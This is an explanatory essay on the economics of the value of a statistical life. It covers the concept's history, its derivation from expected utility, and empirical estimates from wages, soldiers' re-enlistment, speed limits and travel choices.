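# The Value of a Statistical Life and the Pricing of Small Risks of Death

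## What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group could expect one fewer death, so their VSL is $10 million. The example comes from *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of questions and answers from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on how it values the lives that cleaner air and water may save. The agency's default VSL is close to that, at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars.

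"Expect" has its statistical sense here. If an average of 1,000 of the 100,000 people would otherwise die during the year, that average falls to 999. The actual count would still vary by thirty or so either way by chance, and nobody could identify afterwards which survivor the payments had saved. Economists call the death avoided a statistical death, meaning one death expected across a group when nobody can say in advance who will die. The baseline risk is each person's initial chance of dying, here 1,000 in 100,000.

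People respond very differently to an identified death, which is the death of a particular, known person, than to a statistical one. Schelling (1968), in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, imagined a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers would flood the post office with coins for her. But few of them would send money if they were told that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would get worse and slightly more patients would die as a result.

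The line between statistical and identified deaths is not sharp. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, treat the distinction as depending on how much people know about differences in risk. If a construction project will probably kill one worker and all the workers seem equally exposed, the life at stake is statistical. It becomes an identified life once somebody learns which worker will be standing on the bad scaffold, although the number of deaths has not changed.

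### Why the figure is not the price of a life

Each person in the example offered $100, and nobody offered $10 million. Multiplying by 100,000 changes the units, much as a wholesaler can quote apples by the ton without assuming that any one customer wants a ton.

To escape certain death, a person would probably pay everything they own and can borrow, which for most people is far less than $10 million. In the standard economic model, a person's payment for safety can never exceed their wealth, however large the risk, and *Peeling back the onion* (Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo, 2017) uses this ceiling as a check on surveys. There may be no sum, $10 million or more, that the same person would accept in return for dying for certain. Money is useless to a dead person who has nobody to leave it to, so, as Hammitt and Treich show, the compensation such a person requires grows without limit as their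 chance of survival shrinks toward zero.

The VSL depends on how much money people have and what else they want to buy, so it does not measure a person's worth. Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, gives the example of people who would pay $60 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, and $120 if they were twice as rich. The extra wealth would raise their VSL from $6 million to $12 million.

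The term "value of a statistical life" can mislead. EPA has proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction," because the old term calls to mind a mugger demanding your money or your life. The agency adds that the new name would not change the theory, the data or the dollar benefits of any given policy. British officials use "value of preventing a statistical fatality." In 2010 the economist Trudy Ann Cameron called for "euthanizing" the phrase "value of a statistical life," arguing that the word "statistical" is not enough to make readers think of a risk rather than a life.

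### Paying, accepting and adding up

The $100 in the example is a willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a stated reduction in risk. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for a stated increase in risk. People tend to ask more for giving up a good than they would pay to get it, so the two amounts can differ even when the risk is tiny. In Sunstein's example, people would pay $25 to eliminate a risk of 1 in 100,000 but demand $100 to take on a new risk of the same size. The first figure implies a VSL of $2.5 million and the second $10 million. In his view, wages avoid this problem. If a job with an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 pays $600 more, then $600 is both what the worker who takes the job receives and what the worker who refuses it forgoes.

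Governments use the VSL mainly in cost-benefit analysis, which compares the total people would pay for a policy's effects with the policy's total cost. Suppose a water treatment plant would give a town of 100,000 people the risk reduction in the opening example. The residents value that reduction at $10 million, so the plant passes the test if it costs $8 million and fails if it costs $12 million. According to EPA, passing means that those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off. Nobody has to pay the compensation, and the totals don't show who gains and who loses, so the agency treats the result as one input among several. The result often carries considerable weight, and deaths make up most of it. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo cite an official review of the US Clean Air Act in which lower mortality accounted for 95 percent of the monetized benefits between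 1970 and 1990.

This arithmetic assumes that the risks are small. Sunstein says regulators usually deal with risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and EPA puts the upper end at about 1 in 1,000 a year. Analysts now apply the same value of a statistical life to pandemics and a possible AI catastrophe, where the chance of death may be many times larger.

### One chance in a million

Such small risks are easier to discuss in a small unit. In 1984, the decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed the "micromort," a one-in-a-million chance of death, which EPA calls a "micro-risk." A VSL of $10 million equals $10 per micromort, and the people in the opening example were each paying $100 to reduce their risk by ten micromorts.

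Some everyday dangers are about this size. The economist Gary Fromm calculated at the time that a passenger on an American airliner in 1962 ran a risk of about 1.7 in a million per trip; flying has since become much safer. Accidents of all kinds killed 103,030 Americans in 1975, according to a count on the Cato Institute's website. In a population of about 216 million, that is a daily risk of a little more than one in a million per person.

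At $10 per micromort, the 1962 passenger would have paid $17 to make the flight perfectly safe. Fromm calculated 68 cents because he assumed the passenger valued his life at $400,000. Values of around $400,000 came from a different way of valuing a death.

### From lost earnings to risk

For most of their history, attempts to value life started from what people earn. In the seventeenth century, William Petty estimated that the labor of England's six million inhabitants brought in £26 million a year. He multiplied this by twenty, as one would to price land from its annual rent, and arrived at a little over £80 per person. *The Evaluation of Life-Saving* (Linnerooth, 1975) traces the method from Petty through the insurance tables of the 1920s to the American transport agencies of the 1970s, when it was still the most popular one. Economists call it the human-capital approach, and it measures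 the cost of a death as the income the dead person would have earned, with later years discounted.

The earnings-based method had two versions, which differed in whether they counted the loss to the person who died. The "net" version subtracts what people would have consumed themselves, leaving only the loss to everyone else. The economist Rashi Fein pointed out in 1958 that this makes a bachelor who earns $5,000 a year and spends all of it worth nothing. Retired people have a negative value. When a British economist applied the net version to road accidents, Ely Devons replied in 1961 that it was "quantification gone mad," because it implied that the country could reduce its losses by having more old people killed on the roads. The "gross" version doesn't subtract consumption, so it avoids negative values, but it still gives no value to the life of a pensioner without earnings.

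Officials who used the method often apologized for it. In 1972 the US highway safety agency added up the costs of a traffic death and got $200,725, of which $132,000 was lost wages and $10,000 was pain and suffering. Its staff warned readers not to treat the sum as a limit on spending to save lives. Two years later the Department of Transportation more or less used it as one when considering a rule that would require guards on trucks to stop cars from sliding underneath. The department estimated that the guards would prevent 180 deaths a year. It valued preventing those deaths at $200,000 each, or $36 million in total, against costs of $310 million, and rejected the rule. Even if only deaths were counted, the benefits would have exceeded the costs at any value above about $1.7 million per death, so the choice of method could decide the outcome.

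More fundamentally, Schelling saw no reason why the amount a person would pay to remove some probability of death should equal that probability times their future earnings, or bear any fixed relation to it. The economist E. J. Mishan added in 1971 that the gross version makes sense only if the goal of policy is to maximize national output, and that the net version leaves out the feelings of the people who may die. A family can still use a lost-earnings figure to decide how much life insurance to buy, which was the original purpose of the net calculation, but the figure is a poor guide to how much safety people want.

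*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013) traces the alternative to military planning, using the archives of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began as an Air Force project. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike on the Soviet Union. The analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers and recommended sending large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys, to overwhelm the Soviet defenses. They gave the crews' lives no weight because they did not know how to quantify them. This infuriated Air Force commanders, many of whom were former pilots. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, wrote in a memo that training a replacement might cost $10,000, yet the planners might gladly lose $15,000 worth of machines to save the man. He conceded that it might sound "cold-blooded," but argued that they should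 value a crewman's life at the most they would give up to save it.

Hirshleifer asked what the planners would give up. Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot who wrote his dissertation under Schelling, mostly did the same in 1963. From the cost of an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, he inferred that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at at least $1.17 million to $9 million, depending on his assumptions about costs and lives saved. But he also looked at hazard pay, where the pilots made the choice. They accepted an added annual risk of death of 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000 for about $2,280 in extra pay. Dividing the pay by the risk gives between $491,000 and $983,000 per death, but Carlson never did this calculation. Banzhaf's explanation is that Carlson thought commanders made decisions about lives while pilots made decisions only about risks, and saw no reason to convert one into the other.

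In his 1968 essay, Schelling set aside the worth of human life as too "awesome" a subject for an economist and asked what reducing the probability of death is worth, and to whom. His answer to the second question was the people who may die. If a public program lowers their risks, its value is what they would pay for the reduction, and economists can look for that amount in market prices or ask people directly. He answered the complaint that economists have no competence to put an objective value on death by saying that the same is true of cola and Novocain until somebody sells them or asks the customers. His approach is both a technique of measurement and a claim about whose preferences should count. A reader who thinks legislatures should decide about safety can reject that claim without disputing the arithmetic.

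Jacques Drèze set out the basic idea before Schelling, in a 1962 paper on social choice written in French, which English-speaking economists took some time to notice. The British economist Michael Jones-Lee, who had begun publishing on road deaths in 1969, developed the first full theory. In *The Value of Changes in the Probability of Death or Injury*, Jones-Lee (1974) considered a person with a given amount of wealth who may not survive the coming period, and derived the payment that would leave this person exactly as well off after a change in the risk as before it. Under his assumptions, the payment varies smoothly with the risk, so for a small enough change, willingness to pay and willingness to accept are the same per unit of risk. That common rate is the VSL.

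## Deriving the value from one person's trade-off

Jones-Lee derives the value from a model of one person over one period, with a few assumptions about what money is worth to that person if they live and if they die. Economists still use the model to define the VSL and to decide what counts as a sensible answer to a question about small risks.

The person has wealth w and survives the period with probability s, so the baseline risk is 1 − s. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the person lives, wealth w gives utility u(w). If the person dies, it gives v(w), which is the value to them of leaving the money to somebody and may be zero. Weighting each utility by its probability gives the person's expected utility:

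s × u(w) + (1 − s) × v(w)

Andersson and Treich's handbook chapter *The Value of a Statistical Life* (2009) sets out the usual assumptions. At any level of wealth, living is better than dying. An extra dollar is worth more to somebody who will live to spend it than to somebody who can only bequeath it. Each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

Now suppose somebody offers this person a reduction of size e in the chance of dying. Their willingness to pay is the amount P that leaves expected utility exactly where it was:

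(s + e) × u(w − P) + (1 − s − e) × v(w − P) = s × u(w) + (1 − s) × v(w)

The left side of the equation represents the person with a lower risk of death and less money, and the right side represents their original situation. Reversing the signs of e and P gives the willingness to accept an increase in risk.

When e is tiny, the gain and the loss are easy to compare. The purchase moves a probability of e from death to life, which is worth e × (u(w) − v(w)). Each dollar spent costs the person u′(w) in utility if they live and v′(w) if they die, where the prime marks the utility of one more dollar. Setting the gain equal to the loss and dividing P by e gives the formula:

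VSL = (u(w) − v(w)) / (s × u′(w) + (1 − s) × v′(w))

The numerator is the difference in utility between living and dying. The denominator is the expected marginal utility of wealth, which is the utility the person loses per dollar spent, averaged over the two outcomes. Utility has no natural unit, but this doesn't affect the result, because dividing utility by utility per dollar leaves dollars.

### A numerical example

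Suppose a person has $1 million, counting future earnings, gets no utility from bequests, and has a baseline risk of death of 1 in 100. Their utility when alive is ten times the tenth root of their wealth, or about 39.8, and one more dollar would add about 0.00000398. Dividing 39.8 by 0.99 × 0.00000398 gives a VSL of about $10.1 million.

That is ten times everything the person owns. This is possible because the utility curve flattens as wealth grows, so the last dollar adds very little, while death takes away the utility of all the dollars at once. If w stands for lifetime earnings, the old earnings-based method values each death prevented at w. Andersson and Treich point out that the VSL is usually larger, which the same flattening explains. They cite several papers from the 1970s and 1980s in which earnings are a lower limit on the VSL, provided that people care little enough about bequests.

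The assumptions above do not determine the size of the VSL. They also allow utility to follow the square root of wealth instead of the tenth root, which would give the same person a VSL of about $2 million. The more sharply bent curve gives the higher VSL in this example, but Louis Eeckhoudt and James Hammitt showed in 2004 that greater aversion to financial risk can raise or lower the VSL when bequests matter.

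Andersson and Treich also consider a two-period model in which the person chooses how much to save, and the formula hardly changes. Models with many periods are mainly useful for studying age. Andersson and Treich find no theoretical support for the common belief that the VSL must decline as people get older. The VSL may instead follow consumption over a person's life, rising at first and falling later.

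### Four predictions

The model restricts how payments can change with the risk or the person's wealth. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo derive four such restrictions and use them to test whether survey answers can be valid measures of the VSL.

Their main test is near-proportionality, meaning that for small risks, a reduction twice as large should be worth almost exactly twice as much. The payments below solve the equation for the person in the example.

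| Reduction in the risk of death | Payment | Payment for twice the reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $101.00 | $202.00 | 1.9999 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,009.54 | $2,017.96 | 1.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,045 | $19,979 | 1.989 |

Expected utility is linear in probability, so every additional 1 in 100,000 chance of survival adds the same amount of utility at a given level of wealth. The ratio is below 2 because, after paying for the first part of the reduction, the person has slightly less money left and is slightly more likely to survive and need the money. In this example, the shortfall is about equal to the share of wealth spent on the first payment, which is 0.01 percent in the top row and 1 percent in the bottom row.

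This result applies only to small changes in risk. Willingness to pay is zero when there is no risk reduction, and it follows a smooth curve whose slope at zero is the VSL. Over a short enough stretch the curve is almost straight, so the payment is nearly proportional to the risk reduction. In Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo's terms, the elasticity of the payment (its percentage change for each one percent change in the risk reduction) approaches 1 as the reduction approaches zero. The derivation does not justify extending the line to large risks. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) explains why the average payment per unit of risk then differs from the VSL.

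Small differences in baseline risk should have almost no effect on the payment. If the example person's baseline risk doubled from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the VSL would rise only from $10.1 million to $10.2 million. It rises because somebody who is more likely to die has less use for the money they keep. Economists call this the dead-anyway effect. Raising the baseline risk by 1 in 10,000, the difference Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo used in their survey, would raise the VSL by about a hundredth of a percent.

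Even the direction of the dead-anyway effect depends on a model's assumptions. Friedrich Breyer and Stefan Felder found in 2005 that it disappears if people can buy annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. In another model, where people can also spend on their own protection, a higher baseline risk may lower the payment. A survey can therefore test whether the effect is close to zero, but learning whether it is positive or negative would settle little.

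The baseline here is the chance of dying from any cause. A helmet that halves a risk of 2 in 100,000 and a water filter that removes a fiftieth of a risk of 50 in 100,000 both improve the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000. If the two kinds of death are equally bad, the helmet and the filter are therefore worth the same. People may find this odd because halving a risk sounds much better than reducing it by a fiftieth.

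Payments should also not fall as wealth rises. Richer people lose more by dying, which raises the numerator of the formula, and they lose no more utility with each dollar they give up, so the denominator does not rise. Under these assumptions the VSL must increase with wealth, but they don't determine how fast. In the numerical example, the VSL is exactly proportional to wealth. Other utility curves would give a different relation, so the test requires only that payments don't fall.

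The remaining prediction is that no one will pay more than their wealth, which is a very weak test for small risks. Someone with $1 million who offered all of it to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would pass, even though the implied VSL would be an absurd $100 billion. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo instead compare payments with income, which is easier to ask about and usually a tighter limit, though a person with savings could pay more than a year's income without contradicting the model.

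### What the straight line rests on

This derivation assumes that people maximize expected utility, and experiments have shown for decades that they often don't. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, and 80 percent took the certain amount. But when the choice was between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, 65 percent chose the larger prize. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who maximizes expected utility would choose the same prize both times. The pattern violates the independence axiom, the rule that a person's preference between two gambles should not change when both are mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportions.

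Near-proportionality can hold despite such violations. In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (1982), Machina showed that the basic tools and results of expected utility theory need only smooth preferences over probability distributions. Smoothness means that a slight change in the probabilities never causes a jump in how much a person likes a gamble. Such preferences may curve over the whole range of probabilities and still be almost linear over a small part of it. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo cite Hammitt's 2000 argument, which draws on later work by Machina, that near-proportionality requires only local linearity in probability.

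Local linearity preserves the straight line, but it does not preserve the slope that expected utility would give. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, and in the related rank-dependent theory, people treat a probability as if it were some other number. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2006), in *Willingness to pay for reductions in health risks when probabilities are distorted*, worked out what this does to the VSL. Let g(s) be the weight that a person gives to a survival chance of s, and g′(s) the rate at which this weight rises as s rises. Then:

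VSL = g′(s) × (u(w) − v(w)) / (g(s) × u′(w) + (1 − g(s)) × v′(w))

If g(s) equals s, this is the original formula. In experiments, people usually overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and they react most strongly to changes near impossibility and near certainty. Someone with a low risk of death is close to certain survival, where g is steep. Using a curve fitted to earlier experiments on health, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt calculate a slope of about 3.8 at a baseline risk of 0.5 percent. With the same utilities, this would make the VSL almost four times as high. They advise caution about this figure because the experiments behind the curve did not use probabilities that small. They also warn that a steep slope magnifies errors in measuring utility, which makes estimates unstable.

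The slope also changes quickly in this region, so small differences in baseline risk may matter after all. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt show that willingness to pay can fall as the baseline rises, a pattern Kerry Smith and William Desvousges had found in a survey in 1987. A person who weights probabilities in this way can therefore fail the baseline test without being confused about the question.

Proportionality may also fail, depending on which risk people have in mind when they weight it. Suppose the weight on dying grows with the square root of the risk. If people apply it to a total risk of 1,000 in 100,000, lowering that risk by two in 100,000 is worth 2.0005 times as much as lowering it by one, before any effect of wealth. If they consider only a single hazard of 2 in 100,000, removing all of it is worth 3.4 times as much as removing half. The payment rises more than proportionally in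 both cases, so this weighting cannot explain why some people offer nearly the same sum for a small reduction and a large one.

Kahneman and Tversky used Russian roulette to illustrate how much people value certainty. People would pay much more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to reduce the number from four to three. *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) retells the example and adds that the two payments should be equal under expected utility. That holds only if a dollar is worth as much to the dead as to the living. Under the standard model's assumptions, a player facing four bullets would pay more than a player facing one, because the first player is less likely to survive to spend the money.

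### Thresholds

If a person has a threshold, their willingness to pay is not proportional to the risk reduction. Hammitt gives the example of a person who pays for a reduction only if it is large enough to seem meaningful. If that person's threshold is 5 in 100,000, they will pay nothing for a reduction of 4 in 100,000 and perhaps $500 for one of 5 in 100,000. The curve jumps, so it has no useful slope, and the VSL that an analyst calculates depends on the size of the reduction they asked about. A threshold can also apply to the level of risk that remains. Someone who regards any risk below 10 in 100,000 as zero might pay to reduce a risk from 12 to 9 in 100,000, but nothing more to reduce it to 6.

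People seem to ignore some very small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people either ignored or overweighted highly unlikely events, and they drew their weighting curve with gaps at both ends. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami argue that rank-dependent theory and the later, cumulative version of prospect theory account for the overweighting but not the neglect. Their best evidence comes from insurance experiments that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1978. As losses became rarer and larger, with the expected loss held constant, far fewer people bought insurance once the probability fell below a certain level, even at subsidized premiums. Those losses were financial, however. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami also mention a risk of death, noting that only 10 to 20 percent of American motorists wore seat belts voluntarily before 1985. But drivers who overrate their own skill would behave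 the same way without ignoring the risk they thought they faced.

A threshold is hard to defend as a considered preference about survival. Ten safety measures that each remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 improve a person's chances as much as one that removes a risk of 10 in 100,000, yet the person with the threshold would reject each of the ten and pay for the one. But nobody has time to think about every tiny risk, and ignoring them may be a reasonable habit. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo want policy to reflect people's actual interests, which may differ from the preferences that best explain their behavior. They would use survey answers for this purpose only if the answers are consistent with the standard model. Someone who thinks well-informed people could still have thresholds would not accept that condition, and would have to value each size of risk reduction separately.

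## Measuring the value from wages and purchases

Since the 1970s, economists have divided extra pay by extra risk for civilian workers, a calculation Carlson never did for his pilots. US agencies base their VSL mainly on the results. Economists call such evidence revealed preference because it comes from people's choices, such as which jobs they accept and which safety products they buy.

Suppose two jobs are identical except that one kills an extra 1 in 25,000 workers each year and pays $400 a year more. Dividing $400 by 1/25,000 gives a VSL of $10 million.

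Real jobs differ in many ways at once, so economists use a regression, a statistical technique that estimates how pay changes with risk among workers who are alike in other recorded respects. They start with a survey of workers' wages, schooling, experience and region. They then give each worker the annual fatality rate for that worker's industry and occupation, which is the number of deaths divided by the number of workers. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, sets out the standard equation, which in words is:

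hourly wage = constant + b × fatality rate + effects of other traits of the worker and job + error

The number b is the extra hourly pay that goes with one more unit of risk. In the example, $400 spread over a working year of 2,000 hours is 20 cents an hour, and a risk of 1 in 25,000 is 4 in 100,000. So b is 5 cents an hour for each extra death per 100,000 workers. Multiplying 5 cents by 2,000 hours and then by 100,000 gives a VSL of $10 million again.

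Most researchers use the logarithm of the wage instead, because it fits the data better. In that version b is a percentage. If each extra death per 100,000 adds 0.2 percent to pay, someone earning $25 an hour receives 5 cents and has a VSL of $10 million, while someone earning $50 receives 10 cents and has a VSL of $20 million. Studies usually report the VSL for the average wage.

The result is an average over people who have chosen different jobs. Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen, who worked out the theory in 1976, assumed that employers who find safety expensive to provide tend to hire workers who don't mind danger much. As Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, the extra pay in a dangerous job such as logging therefore only has to satisfy the people willing to do it. A bank clerk might want several times as much extra pay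 to become a logger, and the regression cannot measure that amount.

### What can bias the regression

Dangerous jobs are often unpleasant in other ways. Roofing, for example, is hot, dirty and hard on the knees. If employers pay extra for these conditions and a regression omits them, it will attribute the whole premium to the risk of death, and the estimated VSL will be too high. Omitting nonfatal injuries can cause the same error, yet only 39 percent of the 1,025 estimates that Viscusi collected come from equations that include them. If a dangerous job has attractions that the regression omits, the estimate will be too low instead.

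Industries also pay different wages for reasons unrelated to danger, and some economists have suspected since the 1990s that these differences explain the apparent reward for risk. Researchers usually address this by comparing workers only within the same industry. But Lee and Taylor (2017) point out in *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job* that the estimates are very sensitive to how researchers make this comparison.

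Differences in ability probably push the estimated VSL down. Productive workers can earn high wages and may give up some of that pay for safer jobs, so high pay and safety go together in the data, which hides part of the premium for danger. When Thomas DeLeire and colleagues modeled this sorting in 2013, their VSL estimates rose by roughly $9 million. Skill at avoiding accidents has the opposite effect. If a job attracts people with this skill, but the employer has to pay enough to recruit a clumsier worker too, the premium reflects a higher risk than the recorded one.

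Some researchers control for ability by following the same people from job to job, so that fixed traits don't affect the comparison. But when a roofer becomes a clerk, much more changes than the risk of falling. In *Birds of a Feather*, Aldy uses married couples instead. People tend to marry partners with similar attitudes to risk, so information about one spouse can help control for the other's unobserved traits.

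The fatality rates also contain errors. A national average for an industry and occupation may be far from the risk at a particular workplace, and random errors of this kind pull b toward zero, which makes the VSL too low. Counting deaths at each workplace doesn't solve this, because deaths are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of how safe the workplace is. The average American factory in Lee and Taylor's data had 45 employees. Even in the most dangerous industries, which lost about 28 workers per 100,000 a year, a factory of that size would average one death about every eighty years.

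The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now compiles a Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. Viscusi, in *Using data from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, writes that the census has reduced both the errors in measured death rates and the uncertainty of the VSL. Estimates that use the census also tend to be higher, as one would expect if errors had lowered the older ones.

Workers' beliefs about risk may differ from even a perfectly measured fatality rate. If workers notice only half the difference in risk between two jobs, they will ask for only half the premium, and the estimated VSL will be half what it should be. If they exaggerate the difference, the estimate will be too high. Exaggerating every job's risk by the same amount would not affect the estimate, because the differences between jobs would stay the same. Researchers have therefore studied people who have good reason to know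 the risk, or asked people what they think it is.

### Whether workers get paid for risk at all

The method also assumes that workers can refuse a dangerous job and find a safer one. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies workers' pay, objects that the theory requires full employment, with no worker wanting to swap jobs with anyone whose work they could do. Real labor markets usually have unemployment. Someone who takes a dangerous job because there is no other gets little or no extra pay for the risk. In a regression, that would look like indifference to death, so the VSL would understate what safety is worth to the worker.

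In January 2026 a *New York Times* article explained the VSL using the example of lumberjacks who earn an extra $1,000 a year for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) replied, following the economist Peter Dorman, that no evidence shows workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. Some studies fail to find a wage premium for risk. Ikuho Kochi and Laura Taylor, for example, found in 2011 that people who drive for a living get no extra pay for the risk of a road accident. But Lee and Taylor found a premium using random changes in safety, so the claim that there is no evidence is too strong.

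### Selective publication

A VSL estimate that is negative or indistinguishable from zero looks like a mistake. Researchers may leave it out of their papers, or journals may reject papers that report it. The average of the published estimates is then too high.

Analysts can look for this by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. Imprecise estimates can be far too high or far too low, and if all were published, the errors would roughly balance. When the low estimates go unpublished, the remaining imprecise ones are mostly too high. So analysts plot each estimate against its standard error, a measure of its imprecision, then fit a line and extend it to a standard error of zero to approximate the estimate a perfectly precise study would produce.

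Chris Doucouliagos, Tom Stanley and Margaret Giles did this in 2012 with the best estimate from each of 39 studies. The correction cut the average by 70 to 80 percent, to $1.1 million. Viscusi suspected that the trouble lay in using only the best estimates, since authors may pick the one that agrees with earlier work. He compared 68 such picks with all 1,025 estimates in the same studies, in 2015 dollars:

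| Sample | Average before correction | Corrected | Corrected, with fatality census data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,025 estimates | $12.0 million | $8.1 million | $11.4 million |
| 68 best estimates | $12.2 million | $3.5 million | $4.4 million |

Viscusi prefers the results for all estimates, which are close to the values US agencies were using, and concludes that the agencies have good reason to rely on this literature. An earlier analysis, *The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates*, found no statistically significant publication selection among labor market studies that used the fatality census.

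This defense is reasonable but not decisive. The 1,025 estimates average fifteen per study, and many are variations that economists ran to check a result they thought more credible. A reader who trusts economists to know which of their own models is best would settle on $3.5 million, while one who thinks they choose the most respectable answer would settle on a figure nearer $8 million. In both samples, the average falls by about a third or more.

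### Factories, soldiers and speed limits

Researchers can address biased regressions more directly by finding cases where something outside people's control changed the risk or the price of avoiding it. Between 1987 and 1997, the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, picked factories at random within twenty dangerous industries and inspected them without warning. Lee and Taylor compared inspected and uninspected factories in a sample of 65,700. Inspections reduced deaths by about 1.4 per 10,000 production workers a year, roughly half the usual rate. Afterwards, pay at the inspected factories fell behind pay elsewhere.

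For each 1 in 10,000 reduction in risk from the inspections, production workers earned 20 to 25 cents an hour less than they otherwise would have. Multiplying 20 cents by 2,000 hours and by 10,000 gives $4 million in 1997 dollars, or $5.7 million in 2016 dollars. Lee and Taylor's estimates range from about $6 million to $8 million, and from $8 million to $10 million with fringe benefits included. Managers and clerks, whom the inspections did little to protect, had no measurable change in pay.

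These results support the idea that employers pay more for dangerous work. They also raise doubts about the older studies, because when Lee and Taylor ran conventional regressions on the factories in their sample, they got VSLs from under $50,000 to over $100 million, depending on the details of the regression.

The inspections were random, but they may have changed more than the risk of death. They probably also prevented nonfatal injuries, which Lee and Taylor could not measure. If pay was lower partly because there were fewer injuries, the estimated VSL is too high. The inspections also reduced production workers' output per hour by about 10 percent, which alone might have held wages down. Lee and Taylor get similar results whether or not they adjust for productivity, so lower productivity is probably not the main reason for the lower pay.

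Estimates from US Army data are much lower. Greenberg and colleagues studied almost 430,000 soldiers who finished their first term between 2002 and 2010 and had to decide whether to stay. The Army changed its re-enlistment bonuses often and without warning, and soldiers could not negotiate them. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised the death rate much more in some occupations than in others. For infantrymen, the chance of dying over a four-year term rose from 3.5 in 1,000 in 2002 to 24.6 in 1,000 in 2007.

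An extra $1,000 of bonus raised the share of soldiers who re-enlisted by 0.46 percentage points. An extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death over four years lowered it by about 0.26 points. About $565 more in bonus would therefore offset an extra 1 in 1,000 risk, which implies a VSL of $565,000. Across different versions of the model, the average VSL was generally between $500,000 and $900,000 in 2019 dollars.

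Soldiers probably know their risks better than most workers do. The news media reported deaths regularly, and 61 percent of the soldiers in the study had already deployed to a combat zone. Some likely biases would mean that the true VSL is even lower than the estimate. The Army may have raised bonuses where re-enlistment was falling, which would make bonuses look less effective than they were. Deaths were also so closely correlated with injuries that Greenberg and colleagues could not separate the two. But some soldiers may want to see combat, which would offset part of their dislike of the danger.

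The VSL also varied widely among soldiers. For men in combat occupations, it was $180,000 at a four-year risk of 1 in 1,000, $370,000 at 8 in 1,000 and $2.02 million at 24 in 1,000. The dead-anyway effect would raise the VSL by only about 2 percent over that range. At 8 in 1,000, men in noncombat occupations had a VSL of $2.8 million, more than seven times the figure for men in combat occupations. This is strong evidence that people who mind danger less choose more dangerous work.

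Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, studied states' decisions to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, which the federal government allowed in 1987. In the states that raised it, drivers went only about 2 miles per hour faster (2.5 in the version published in 2004), but the fatality rate rose by roughly 35 percent. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost, worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars at the average wage.

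This is an upper bound, since a state that valued a statistical life at more than $1.54 million should have kept the old speed limit. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also used the differences between states to estimate the VSL itself, and mostly got lower but very imprecise figures. The bound would fall to $770,000 if drivers valued their time at half their wage. It also depends on state politicians having known roughly how many people would die and having wanted what the drivers wanted.

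### Ferries, helicopters and air bags

Purchases can reveal a VSL in the same way as wages. *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life* (León and Miguel, 2016) studies travelers between Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and its international airport, which are separated by an estuary with no bridge. People from dozens of countries faced the same choice among a few dangerous vehicles. León and Miguel interviewed 561 travelers about 1,793 trips. From accident records since 2005, they calculated the risk of death per 100,000 passenger trips as 2.55 by water taxi, 3.88 by hovercraft, 4.43 by ferry and 18.41 by helicopter.

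The ferry costs $2 and takes about 100 minutes, including a bus ride. The water taxi costs $40 and takes 45 minutes. If safety were the only difference, anyone who paid the extra $38 to remove a risk of 1.88 in 100,000 would have a VSL of at least $2 million. But the water taxi also saves 55 minutes. For someone who values their time at $30 an hour, the time saved is worth $27.50, which leaves $10.50 for safety and lowers the minimum VSL to about $560,000. At $42 an hour, the time saved is worth more than the extra fare, so taking the water taxi is no evidence of how much someone values safety.

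León and Miguel used a statistical model to combine all the trips, including earlier ones made when some vehicles were out of service. When the model included only risk and cost, with travel time counted as a cost, the average VSL was about $295,000 for African travelers and $1.01 million for others. Their main estimates, which also account for comfort, crowding and similar features, were $577,000 and $924,000 respectively. Although the African travelers were mostly well off, the change in their figure shows how much the unpriced features of a purchase can affect the estimate.

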